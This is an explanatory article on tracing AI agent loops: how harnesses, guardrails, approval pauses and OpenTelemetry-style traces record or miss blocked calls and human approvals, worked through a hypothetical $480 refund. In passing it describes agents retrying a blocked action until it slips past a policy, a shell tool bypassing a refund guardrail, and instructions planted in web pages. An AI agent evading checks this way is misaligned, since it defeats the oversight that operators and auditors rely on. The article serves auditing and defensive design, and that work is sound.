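# Tracing tool calls, guardrails and escalation triggers in AI agent decision loops

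## What an agent decision loop is and what a trace of it contains

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions, commands or outside services that look something up or change something. For example, a support agent can read an order from a database and issue a refund, and a coding agent can edit files and run tests. The model writes its tool calls as text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs them, assembles the model's input and enforces limits. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also stores state, recovers from failures and decides when a run may stop.

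An agent's decision loop is a repeated cycle in which the model chooses an action, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern by having a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia queries. Most agents still follow it, according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

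A program can use a language model without any such loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots and text classifiers as agents, because the model does not control the course of the work. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), an experiment with a banking assistant, compared a fixed pipeline with a loop. In the pipeline, the bank's software did every relevant lookup in advance and the model returned a list of actions. In the loop, the model called one tool, received the result and chose the next, for up to twenty steps. An auditor has one or two decisions to examine in the pipeline but up to twenty in the loop, each depending on earlier results.

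### The loop, step by step

A run begins with the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds the first context from tool definitions, general instructions, a note on permissions, facts about the user's machine and, last, the user's request. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, command or outside service with given arguments. Many models first write reasoning text, called the chain of thought. The harness checks the call, runs it if it passes, and adds the call and its result to the context for the next reply. A reply with no tool call ends the run.

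```
context = instructions + tool definitions + user's request
check_input(context)

while steps, cost and refusals are within limits:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return check_output(reply)         # the run ends

    for each call in reply:
        verdict = check_call(call)         # allow, block or ask
        if verdict is "ask":
            verdict = ask_person(call)     # the run pauses
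        if verdict is "allow":
            result = check_result(run(call))
        else:
            result = "refused: " + reason
        context = context + call + result

stop, or pass the run to a person          # over a limit
```

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) shows that without the checks, the loop takes only a few lines, even for a robot. Its design permits exactly one tool call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict. Software agents often request several calls at once. The harness described in *How the agent loop works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, can run read-only calls in parallel but runs calls that change something one at a time. A trace of such a run needs timestamps or links between steps, because the order of lines in a file may not match the order of events.

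When Anthropic's harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refused call can therefore be the whole reason for the agent's next step, even though it changes nothing in the outside world.

### Where a check or a person can intervene

A guardrail is an automatic check that can allow, change or block an input, an action or an output. It may be a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, or a second model that reads the proposed action. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. An escalation trigger is a condition that pauses or ends a run and passes the decision to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical conditions.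 It distinguishes triggers from two simpler arrangements, in which a person approves every consequential action beforehand or reviews the results afterwards.

The loop offers six places for these controls:

- On the user's input, a guardrail can turn away a request before the model does any work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also describes running this check alongside the model, which saves time but may waste whatever the model has done by then.
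- Before a tool call, the harness can check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or ask a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists all four.
- On a tool's result, a check can strip out private data, or catch instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or email for the model to read.
- At a handoff, where one agent passes the task to another, a check can restrict what the second agent receives and what it may do.
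- On the final output, a guardrail can validate or redact the answer before it reaches the user.
- On running totals, the harness can stop a run that exceeds a set number of steps, a cost or a count of refusals.

The check before a tool call matters most when the action is hard to undo. One version of the banking assistant in *The Harness Is the Model* sent every call that would change the bank's records, and every message to the customer, to a reviewer. The reviewer was the same model, given the bank's manual and the conversation. If the reviewer blocked a call, the harness did not run it and gave the agent the reason. Such checks may cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex confines its own shell tool to a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails.

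Handoffs differ in how much of the conversation they pass to the next agent. In OpenAI's toolkit, the receiving agent takes over the latest state of the conversation. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, so the parent's context doesn't include the steps that led to it. Anyone reconstructing the run also needs the subagent's own record.

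Limits on totals catch problems that don't show up in any single call. Wang and colleagues describe agents that delegate to subagents in an endless chain, as well as agents that stop before the work is done. Anthropic's toolkit has no default cap on turns or spending, though the company calls a budget a good default for agents in production. OpenAI recommends having a person take over once repeated failures pass a threshold. Counting refusals can serve the same purpose, since ten blocked calls in a row suggest that the agent keeps looking for a way around the rule, even though a single one may be an ordinary mistake.

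A guardrail's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, 20 of them dangerous, and a guardrail blocks 15 of the dangerous calls and 49 of the harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. Its false-positive rate is only 49 in 980, or 5%, but 49 of the 64 calls it blocked were harmless. A trace must include blocked calls for anyone to calculate either rate.

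### Transcripts, traces and spans

A transcript is the full text of a run: messages, any visible reasoning, tool calls and results. A trace is a structured record of the run, made up of spans in order. Each span is one timed unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call, and links to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open recording standard, provides common names for spans. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms. The difference matters when someone needs to know how long a step took or which earlier step caused it, because plain text may not record either.

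Bolin shows what Codex sends back to the model after a single tool call. One item holds the tool's name, its arguments (a command to display a file, and the folder to run it in) and an identifier. A second item holds the command's output and the same identifier, so a reader can match the result to the request. Neither item has a field for the time, the rule that applied or the person who approved the call, and the model can continue without them. The model's reasoning is included as a short summary and an encrypted block, so a human reader can read only the summary.

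The context is also a poor record of a run because the harness rewrites it. When a long run nears the limit on how much text the model can read at once, the harness compacts the context, replacing older messages with a summary. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks on every cycle whether compaction is needed. Anthropic warns that the summary may not keep specific instructions from early in the conversation. Its toolkit therefore lets developers archive the full transcript before compaction by attaching a hook, which is their own code that the harness runs at a set point in the loop. In Codex, part of what replaces the older messages is also encrypted.

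### Debugging, monitoring and auditing

People use traces for debugging, live monitoring and auditing. When debugging, a developer wants to know why a run failed, and can often rerun the task if the trace has a gap. Live monitoring follows a run in progress, so the data must arrive in time for a person or program to act on it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines auditing as a systematic and possibly independent examination of past behaviour against a set of prescribed properties. An auditor cannot fill a gap by rerunning last month's refund, and often has to establish that a person consented to an action or that a forbidden step never took place.

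Much of the available tooling suits developers best. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse produce detailed traces that typically cover one application. Company-wide audit logs gather events from many systems, but they do not record the authority an agent acted under as its work moved between them. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) points out that observability tools collect data for later inspection and do not directly influence the run. To prevent harm, a monitor must be connected to a guardrail or to a person who can halt the agent.

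For auditors, records are usually weakest on what happens outside the successful path. They often omit or barely represent errors, retries, approvals and handoffs, according to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

### An example: a refund of $480

In a hypothetical shop, a support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $200. A customer writes that order 7731 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

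| Step | Event | In a log of successful tool calls? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund | No |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order, which cost $480 | Yes |
| 3 | The agent requests a refund of $480 | No |
| 4 | The rule blocks the call, and the harness returns the reason to the agent | No |
| 5 | The agent asks for approval; the harness pauses the run and sends a supervisor an approval prompt | No |
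| 6 | The supervisor approves | No |
| 7 | The agent requests the refund again, and the harness runs it | Yes |
| 8 | The agent emails the customer | Yes |
| 9 | The agent reports that the task is done, and the run ends | No |

Many simple logs keep a line only for each tool call that succeeded. For this run, such a log would contain three:

```
look_up_order   order=7731                    ok
issue_refund    order=7731   amount=480.00    ok
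send_email      order=7731   type=refund      ok
```

All three lines are accurate. They would also be identical if the rule had been switched off that day and no supervisor had heard of the case. An auditor who has only this log cannot answer the following questions:

- Did anyone approve the refund, and did that person have the authority to do so?
- Did the approval come before the money went out?
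- Which order and amount did the supervisor see in the approval prompt?
- Had the agent already tried the refund, and did it change anything between attempts?
- Which rule blocked the first attempt, and what was the limit at the time?
- What had the customer asked for?

Nian and colleagues use a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. They argue that if the record holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy. The shop's record likewise doesn't establish whether the agent complied with the $200 rule or violated it. Nian and colleagues call this result undecidable, and they show that one missing field can cause it, however many events the log contains. Real records can have the same problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*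 (2026) cites work in which researchers replayed agents' runs through automatic rule-checkers and found that missing approvals and timestamps limited what they could verify.

Completeness is the degree to which a record holds every action, decision and field needed to answer an auditor's questions. Nian and colleagues propose numerical measures of it. The three lines may be enough for an accountant to add up the month's refunds. To show whether the agent kept to the $200 rule, the shop would also have to record steps 3 to 6, with times, the version of the rule, the supervisor's identity and the contents of the approval prompt.

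Even then, the trace would hold only what reached the harness. The "ok" beside the refund is the payment service's reply, and the $480 may still have failed to arrive. Anthropic makes the same point about a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To confirm the refund, an auditor would have to check the payment service's own accounts.

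## How a run is recorded: the OpenTelemetry conventions for AI agents

If the shop in the refund example records its traces using the open standard OpenTelemetry, outside auditors don't have to learn a custom format first. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI (GenAI) set the names of the spans in an agent's trace and of the fields inside them. The project also publishes free recording software. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough for developers, the coding assistant VS Code Copilot produces such a trace for every interaction. Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for its developer platform in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026).

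A trace can follow the naming conventions exactly and still be incomplete. For example, it might omit the amount of a refund, the rule that blocked it and the supervisor's consent.

### How distributed tracing works

Engineers developed distributed tracing for websites on which one click sets off work in many separate services. Google described an early system, Dapper, in 2010. The method has four steps:

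1. The first service to receive a request creates a trace identifier, which is a long random number, and opens a span.
2. Each piece of work inside that service opens a span of its own. The new span has its own identifier and also holds the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.
3. When the service calls another one, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. Engineers call this pair the context, which is unrelated to the text that a model reads. The second service puts both identifiers on the spans it opens.
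4. Every service sends its finished spans to a central store, which uses the identifiers to assemble them into a tree.

If a service doesn't pass on the trace context, the next service starts a new trace, and the record of one request splits in two. This can happen whenever an agent calls a tool that runs on another company's server.

### The spans and fields of an agent's trace

In an agent's trace, the top span is `invoke_agent`, which covers the whole run. Below it, each call to the model has a `chat` span, and each tool that the harness runs has an `execute_tool` span. The main fields, which OpenTelemetry calls attributes, are these:

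| Attribute | What it holds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The type of step, such as `chat` | Required |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | The agent that ran | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation that the run belongs to | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the harness asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The amount of text the model read and wrote, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Recommended |
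| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped writing, such as `stop` or `tool_calls` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The identifier of the tool call | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool received and returned | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text the model read and wrote | Opt-in |
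| `error.type` | The class of error | Required if the step failed |

For a tool call that succeeds, the operation name is the only attribute that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires in every case. Two traces can therefore both follow the conventions and differ widely in what they record.

Coverage can also vary from tool to tool. Recording software typically hooks into an agent framework and creates spans automatically, but it may miss a tool that the developer's own code runs directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand. If a developer forgets, the agent's calls to that tool may leave no `execute_tool` spans.

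The provider name in a trace is the recording software's best guess, because many companies host other companies' models behind the same interface. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate attributes for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, and suggests comparing them with the server's address.

If the input token count falls from 150,000 in one `chat` span to 20,000 in the next, the harness has probably compacted the context, and the model made its later decisions from a summary.

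### The refund as a span tree

The table below shows the $480 refund as a trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings. The times are invented. The last column gives the matching step in the earlier table and is not part of the trace. The example assumes that the agent asks for approval through a tool call, which the harness intercepts and handles itself.

```
                                  start    length   detail               step
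invoke_agent refund_agent         0.0 s   669.1 s
├─ chat model-x                   0.0 s     1.4 s   finish: tool_calls   2
├─ execute_tool look_up_order     1.4 s     0.2 s   call_Kp2             2
├─ chat model-x                   1.6 s     1.5 s   finish: tool_calls   3
├─ chat model-x                   3.1 s     1.3 s   finish: tool_calls   5
├─ chat model-x                 664.4 s     1.2 s   finish: tool_calls   7
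├─ execute_tool issue_refund    665.6 s     0.9 s   call_x9T             7
├─ chat model-x                 666.5 s     1.4 s   finish: tool_calls   8
├─ execute_tool send_email      667.9 s     0.3 s   call_Rb5             8
└─ chat model-x                 668.2 s     0.9 s   finish: stop         9
```

Steps 4 and 6, the block and the approval, have no span. An attentive auditor would notice that the second and third `chat` spans each ended with a tool request and that no tool span followed. Something may have blocked those calls, but a crash, a tool without recording software or a lost span would leave the same pattern. The eleven-minute gap before the fourth `chat` span fits a network failure as well as it fits a supervisor reading an approval prompt.

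The tree also lacks the order number and the amount, both of which appeared in the shop's three-line log. The default trace does have better timing data than the log, and it shows the two unexplained requests.

The shop could make its approval step an ordinary tool. The trace would contain an eleven-minute span named `execute_tool request_approval`. The supervisor's answer would be the tool's result, which is an opt-in attribute. By default, the trace would therefore show that the agent asked for approval but not whether the supervisor agreed.

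A longer wait could split the record across two traces. If the supervisor replies the next morning and the harness resumes the work as a new run, that run may have a new trace identifier. The conversation identifier would then connect the two traces, but recording software has to supply it only when it is available. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have to add it.

### Content that the operator must switch on

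By default, software that follows the conventions doesn't record instructions, messages, or the arguments and results of tool calls. VS Code Copilot, for example, has a separate setting for capturing them. With that setting off, its telemetry (the data a program sends out about its own operation) contains only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations.

Privacy is one reason for the default. Customers' messages contain names, addresses and complaints, and a tool's arguments may include a password or an access key. The engineers who watch for slow responses usually have access to traces, and many of them should not be reading customers' conversations. OpenTelemetry cites this need for separate access rules, along with regulation and the cost of storage.

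Storage costs can rise faster than the length of a run would suggest. The model rereads the conversation at every step, so each `chat` span with content switched on holds the history up to that point. If each step adds *k* tokens, then *n* model calls put

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens of input into the trace. A run of 50 calls that adds 1,000 tokens each time ends with a history of 50,000 tokens, but its spans hold 1,275,000, about 25 times as much. Compaction would reduce the total. In CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry describes coding agents' telemetry as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to make sense of.

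With content off, an auditor of the refund cannot establish:

- which order the agent refunded, and for how much;
- whether the blocked call and the later successful one had the same arguments;
- what reason the harness gave the agent for the block;
- which model call requested which tool, if several calls ran in parallel.

The last gap is easy to overlook because each `execute_tool` span may still have a call identifier, even though the model's output messages, which contain the matching identifier, are missing.

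Turning on the recording of message content would fill in much of this missing information. The second `chat` span would then contain the blocked request for $480, and the input of the third would contain the refusal. Both spans might still lack the version of the rule, the supervisor's name and what the supervisor saw, because the harness may never have put those into the conversation.

For production systems that handle sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under stricter access rules, and putting only a reference to it on the span. The operator's own code, called a hook, uploads the content. This suits auditing better than leaving the content out, but the hook may modify the messages, for instance to remove card numbers, and if the spans also hold content, they receive the modified version. OpenTelemetry also hasn't settled how to write the reference,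 and its specification has a "TODO" there, so an auditor would need the shop's own explanation of how to get from a span to the stored text.

### Sampling, filtering and truncation

Operators of busy websites rarely keep every trace. They keep a sample and discard the rest. Software can select a trace when it starts (head sampling) or after it finishes (tail sampling).

Head sampling uses few resources but has very little information to work with. When the customer's request arrives, nobody knows that it will lead to a blocked refund. Even when a tool span starts, the operation name is the only attribute that OpenTelemetry says the sampler should have. The span's name normally includes the tool, so a sampler that evaluates spans individually could keep every `issue_refund` span. However, the refund amount might not be available at that point, and nobody would know yet whether the call would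 fail. Tail sampling can use all of this information if it is recorded in the trace and the system holds every span until the run ends. Holding the spans may be impractical when an agent waits hours for an approval.

Suppose the shop keeps a random 10% of its traces and makes 12 refunds above $200 in a month. On average, the sample will include 1.2 of those refunds, and there is about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that it will include none. The sample is good enough to estimate how long refunds take, but it cannot show that a supervisor approved each one.

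An operator may apply its existing sampling and redaction rules to an agent without deciding to, because the agent's spans pass through them automatically. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists this as an advantage in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. It saves work, but a rule written for millions of similar page views may discard most of the agent's consequential actions.

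A filter that removes individual spans leaves gaps inside a trace, unlike sampling, which keeps or drops whole traces. In the refund trace, a filter that dropped short tool calls to save money would remove the order lookup and the email, and the agent would appear to have refunded an order it had never opened. An auditor therefore needs the sampling and filtering rules that applied when the traces were recorded, as well as the traces themselves.

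Messages can exceed the size limits of the systems that store them, so OpenTelemetry lets recording software truncate individual messages while preserving the structure around them. The cut is easy to miss because the shortened record is still machine-readable and the standard attributes of an agent's span do not include one that marks a shortened message. For example, if a customer's long email ends with "please do not refund, send a replacement" but the record stops after the first paragraph, a refund looks like the right decision.

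OpenTelemetry advises recording software to run the uploading hook regardless of the sampling decision and before writing messages to the span, so a shop could keep the full text of every conversation even if it keeps only a sample of its traces. Some of that text would then have no matching trace.

### From version 1.37 to the present

The conventions have changed with almost every release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes, which include these:

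| Version | Changes that affect agents' traces |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls; an event for evaluation results |
| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol |
| 1.40 | A span for retrieving documents; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | `invoke_agent` splits in two; a span for workflows; counts of reasoning tokens; tool spans must have the tool's name in their own |

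Before version 1.37 of the conventions, each message produced a separate event. According to Greptime, long conversations generated so many events that developers struggled to search them or match them up. Since version 1.37, the conventions put the message history either on the span or in a single event with the details of the model call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers. Version 1.39 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added conventions for MCP exchanges, which help when a tool runs outside the harness. They can also lead to double counting, because the agent framework and the MCP software may each record the same tool call.

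In version 1.40, OpenTelemetry had one definition of the `invoke_agent` span, with the label CLIENT for an agent on a remote service and INTERNAL as an option for one in the same process as its caller. As of version 1.41, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a separate span for each case. The client span covers services such as AWS Bedrock Agents and has fields for the server's address. The internal span has no such fields because the agent runs inside the program that called it. The steps behind a client span took place on another organization's system, so an auditor may find nothing about them in the trace unless that organization records them and shares the spans.

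The same version added `invoke_workflow` for a process that coordinates several agents. Only frameworks that clearly distinguish a workflow from an agent should use it. CrewAI qualifies because it groups agents into "crews", but Google's ADK records its coordinating agents as ordinary `invoke_agent` spans. As a result, two similar systems can produce trees of different shapes.

In version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions, from April 2026, the GenAI conventions have the status "Development", meaning that names and rules can still change. In June, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, where they could have their own version numbers. That month, the repository's front page had a "TODO" in place of a schema URL, which telemetry can include to identify the version of the conventions it follows. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no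 official release as of August 21.

Some traces will keep using the old names for some time. OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software built on version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to leave their default output unchanged for now and offer the newer names as an option. An auditor who searches a company's traces only for `gen_ai.provider.name` could miss every agent that still records `gen_ai.system`.

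### No standard field for a block or an approval

Version 1.41 has nine standard operation names. They cover three ways of generating text or other content, creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, running a tool, retrieving documents, and computing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). None covers a guardrail's decision, a refused tool call or a human approval, nor do the standard attributes of agent and tool spans. The closest attribute is the finish reason, which may hold a provider's code for a filtered answer. However, it describes how the model's reply ended, which happens before the harness decides whether to run a tool call.

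TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the specification is written for developers. Its fields for an agent's name, identifier and version show which software was behind a failed run, but not who authorized the agent to act or what the limits on that authority were.

The shop can work around this. OpenTelemetry permits custom operation names where no standard one applies, so the harness could write a span called `human_approval` with the supervisor's identity, the time, the contents of the prompt and the identifier of the approved call. It could also record a blocked call as a failed `execute_tool` span with an error type such as `policy_denied`. The shop's own auditor could use both records, but an outside tool would not recognize either name unless it were configured to.

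Automatic format checks do not help much with this problem. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents write the recording code for a framework and check the resulting telemetry with a program called Weaver, and engineers review the work. Such a check can catch a misspelled attribute, but it cannot report a missing approval when the conventions do not mention approvals.

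### OpenInference and other guardrail spans

OpenInference is a rival set of conventions from Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. It requires every span to be labelled with a kind. *GenAI Observability*, an online reference, lists ten kinds, including *GUARDRAIL*. The others are for model calls, embeddings, chains of steps, retrievers, tools, agents, rerankers (which reorder search results), evaluators and prompts, and none is for a person's approval. In the refund trace, the $200 rule could therefore have its own *GUARDRAIL* span between the second and third model calls, and an auditor could find every guardrail check in a month of traces with one search. The verdict and the version of the rule would have to be in the span's other fields.

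Other companies have added guardrail spans in their own ways. In Microsoft's version of the OpenTelemetry software, a guardrail's span should sit beneath the operation it protects, and one operation can have several. An auditor can therefore see which tool call or model call each check applied to. NVIDIA's guardrail software instead puts a `guardrails.request` span at the top, with a `guardrails.rail` span for each active guardrail and further spans for the actions it ran. OpenAI's Agents SDK also has its own guardrail span. A company that uses all of these has a record of its guardrail decisions, but it must search each product's spans separately and needs someone who knows how the names correspond.

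### AgentTrace and its three surfaces

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a broader record. Their Python package sorts events into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers the agent's own functions. The package wraps each public function of the agent and records when it starts, when it finishes or fails, how long it took, and summaries of its arguments and result.
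- The cognitive surface covers the model's prompts and replies, along with any reasoning, plan or reflection that the package can extract from the text.
- The contextual surface covers traffic with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access. For much of this the package relies on OpenTelemetry's existing software, which modifies common programming libraries so that they record their own use.

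Every record has an identifier, a precise time, its surface, and the identifiers of its trace and span. For the refund, an auditor could go from the agent's reasoning about a broken item to the function that issued the refund, and then to the web request that reached the payment service. The link to the web request is the most useful addition to the basic span tree. An `execute_tool` span shows that the harness ran a tool called `issue_refund`, while the contextual span can show which address the tool contacted and what status came back.

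The cognitive surface depends on what the model's maker reveals. With Codex, for example, the package could store only the summary of the reasoning in readable form. The operational surface holds summaries of arguments, which may omit details an auditor needs.

AlSayyad and colleagues say the package has low overhead and records the agent's behavior faithfully, but they report no measurements of either. They also designed it so that a recording failure never stops the agent. If the connection to the central store breaks, the package writes to a local file instead. Most businesses would want this, since a logging fault should not halt customer service. For a $480 refund, though, an auditor might prefer that the harness refuse to pay until it has stored the approval.

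None of the three surfaces is specifically for guardrails or approvals. If a public function of the agent handles the supervisor's answer, the operational surface includes that function's name and a summary of its result. If the harness handles the answer elsewhere, the approval can go unrecorded, as it does in the default OpenTelemetry trace.

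## Where checks are placed: guardrails and approval pauses in the OpenAI Agents SDK

A trace can include a block or an approval only if the harness makes that decision at a definite point. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript, lets developers create such points by attaching guardrails to the user's input, the final output and individual tools, and by making a tool wait for approval. Each control covers a different part of the run, and some tool calls aren't covered by any guardrail.

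### Guardrails on input, output and tools

A guardrail in the SDK is a function the developer writes, and it can call a second model, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A guardrail on input or output returns a true-or-false value called the tripwire. If the value is true, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. A guardrail on a tool can also halt the run this way, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* says it can instead send the model a message and let the run continue.

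| Check | What it covers | When it runs | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | Only the first agent in a chain | Alongside the model by default, or before it if the developer sets `runInParallel: false` | An error ends the run |
| Output guardrail | Only the agent that produces the final answer | After that agent has finished | An error ends the run, and the application does not get the answer |
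| Tool guardrail on arguments | Every call to the tool it is attached to | Before the tool runs | The SDK skips the call and gives the model a message, or an error ends the run |
| Tool guardrail on results | Every call to the tool it is attached to | After the tool has run | The SDK replaces the result with a message, or an error ends the run |

Suppose the shop has a triage agent that hands refund requests to a refund agent, which then hands finished cases to an agent that writes to the customer. The SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last, so it never runs those attached to the refund agent. OpenAI therefore recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

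Tool guardrails apply to function tools, which are functions in the developer's code, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. OpenAI notes that handoffs also bypass them, and an agent wrapped as a tool has no direct option for them. If the refund agent had a shell, it could send a request straight to the payment service without triggering the guardrail on `issue_refund`.

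A guardrail can also be coded incorrectly. An example in OpenAI's JavaScript guide is meant to reject requests for help with maths homework, but the code triggers the tripwire when the second model answers that the request is *not* homework. It would reject ordinary customers and let homework requests through. OpenAI's main guide has the correct condition.

A guardrail can also fail to run properly. In a companion library from OpenAI, a check that fails to execute, for instance because of an invalid model name, counts by default as one that did not trigger. But for cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises blocking the action if the reviewer times out or is unavailable. The shop would likewise need to block refunds when its fraud check fails to run, or a misspelled model name could disable the check without anyone noticing.

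### Why a parallel check can fire too late

If an input guardrail runs alongside the model, the agent can act before the guardrail has an answer. In this invented run, a customer asks for a $60 refund, and a second model takes 4.5 seconds to look for signs of fraud in the request:

```
0.0 s   the fraud check and the agent's model both start
1.4 s   the harness runs look_up_order
3.0 s   the harness runs issue_refund, amount=60.00
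3.9 s   the payment service replies "ok"
4.5 s   the fraud check fires, and the SDK halts the run
```

The tripwire prevents the confirmation email, but the refund has already gone out. With `runInParallel: false`, the agent would not have started until the check finished, and every honest customer would have waited another 4.5 seconds. The shop could also keep the parallel check and add a second one to `issue_refund`, since a guardrail on a tool's arguments always finishes before the tool runs.

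An auditor can find such cases by comparing the end of the guardrail's span with the start of the first tool span. If the tool started before the guardrail finished, the guardrail could not have prevented the call. Output guardrails can never prevent a run's tool calls, because the agent has made them all by the time it gives a final answer.

### How a run pauses for approval and resumes

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for Python developers, sets out how an approval pause works:

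1. The developer marks a tool with `needs_approval`. The value can be `True`, or a function that reads the arguments of each call and decides whether to ask.
2. When the model requests the tool, the SDK looks for a stored decision. If it finds none, it pauses the run without executing the call and returns the pending request, with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The application can convert the paused run to text and save it in a database, so a supervisor can answer hours later.
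4. The application marks the pending call as approved or rejected.
5. The SDK resumes the same run from the saved state. It pauses again if another call needs approval.

For the $200 rule, the shop would need only a few lines:

```
async def above_limit(context, params, call_id):
    return params["amount"] > 200

@function_tool(needs_approval=above_limit)
async def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float): ...
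```

The agent would then make one refund request instead of two, and the SDK would hold it until the supervisor answered. The approval applies to that call's identifier, so the agent cannot get approval for one amount and use it to refund another.

Approvals also apply in more places than guardrails do. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript, they work across the whole run, including after a handoff and inside an agent that another agent uses as a tool. Developers can require approval for the built-in shell and file-editing tools, which tool guardrails do not cover.

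The condition in step 1 can miss cases it is meant to catch. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email needs approval if its subject contains the word "refund". A refund email with the subject "Your money is on its way" would not trigger the condition.

An approval may also cover more than the person intended. The application can store an approval as `always_approve`, which lets later calls to the tool run without a prompt. If it stored a supervisor's approval of the $480 refund this way, the supervisor could also be approving a later refund of $4,000.

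The SDK also does not check that a person was involved. The sample code in OpenAI's main guide prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending call in a loop. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a developer copied it, calls would be approved without anyone reviewing them.

The shop may also change its code during a long wait for approval. OpenAI suggests saving a version marker with the paused run so that the matching code can resume it. An auditor could use the same marker to find out which limit was in force.

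### What the built-in trace records

The SDK records traces by default. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, it stores the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls unless the developer turns this off, so the shop's trace would contain the order number and the $480. Software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions leaves these inputs and outputs out by default. Organizations that use OpenAI's services under a zero-data-retention policy cannot use the SDK's tracing.

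| Event | Span in the default trace | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Yes | Input, output, model and token usage |
| Function tool call | Yes | Tool name, arguments and result |
| Handoff | Yes | The agents on either side |
| Input or output guardrail | Yes | The guardrail's name and whether it fired |
| Tool guardrail | Not specified separately | |
| Approval request or answer | None listed | |

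In an older edition of OpenAI's *Tracing module*, a guardrail span had no field for the reason or the version of the rule. An auditor could see that a check named `refund_limit` fired, but not whether the limit was $200 or $500 that day. Later versions may have more fields.

OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends the built-in trace for debugging approvals but does not list approvals among the contents of a default trace. The saved state holds the pending call, but the application may delete that state once the run resumes. The SDK may never receive the supervisor's name, because in OpenAI's examples the application passes only the pending call and, optionally, whether the decision also applies to later calls. As with OpenTelemetry, the shop would have to add a custom span for the approval.

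Older traces can have further gaps. The release notes *pypi openai-agents 0.9.1* include a fix that makes the shell, file-editing and computer tools produce spans, so the absence of shell commands in an earlier trace is not proof that the agent ran none.

### The checks applied to the refund

The shop could use all of these controls on the $480 refund:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
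|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail, in blocking mode | An abusive or irrelevant request | A believable lie about a broken item |
| Guardrail on the result of `look_up_order` | Planted instructions or card numbers in the order's notes | A wrong price in the database |
| Guardrail on the arguments of `issue_refund` | An amount higher than the order's price | A refund made with a different tool |
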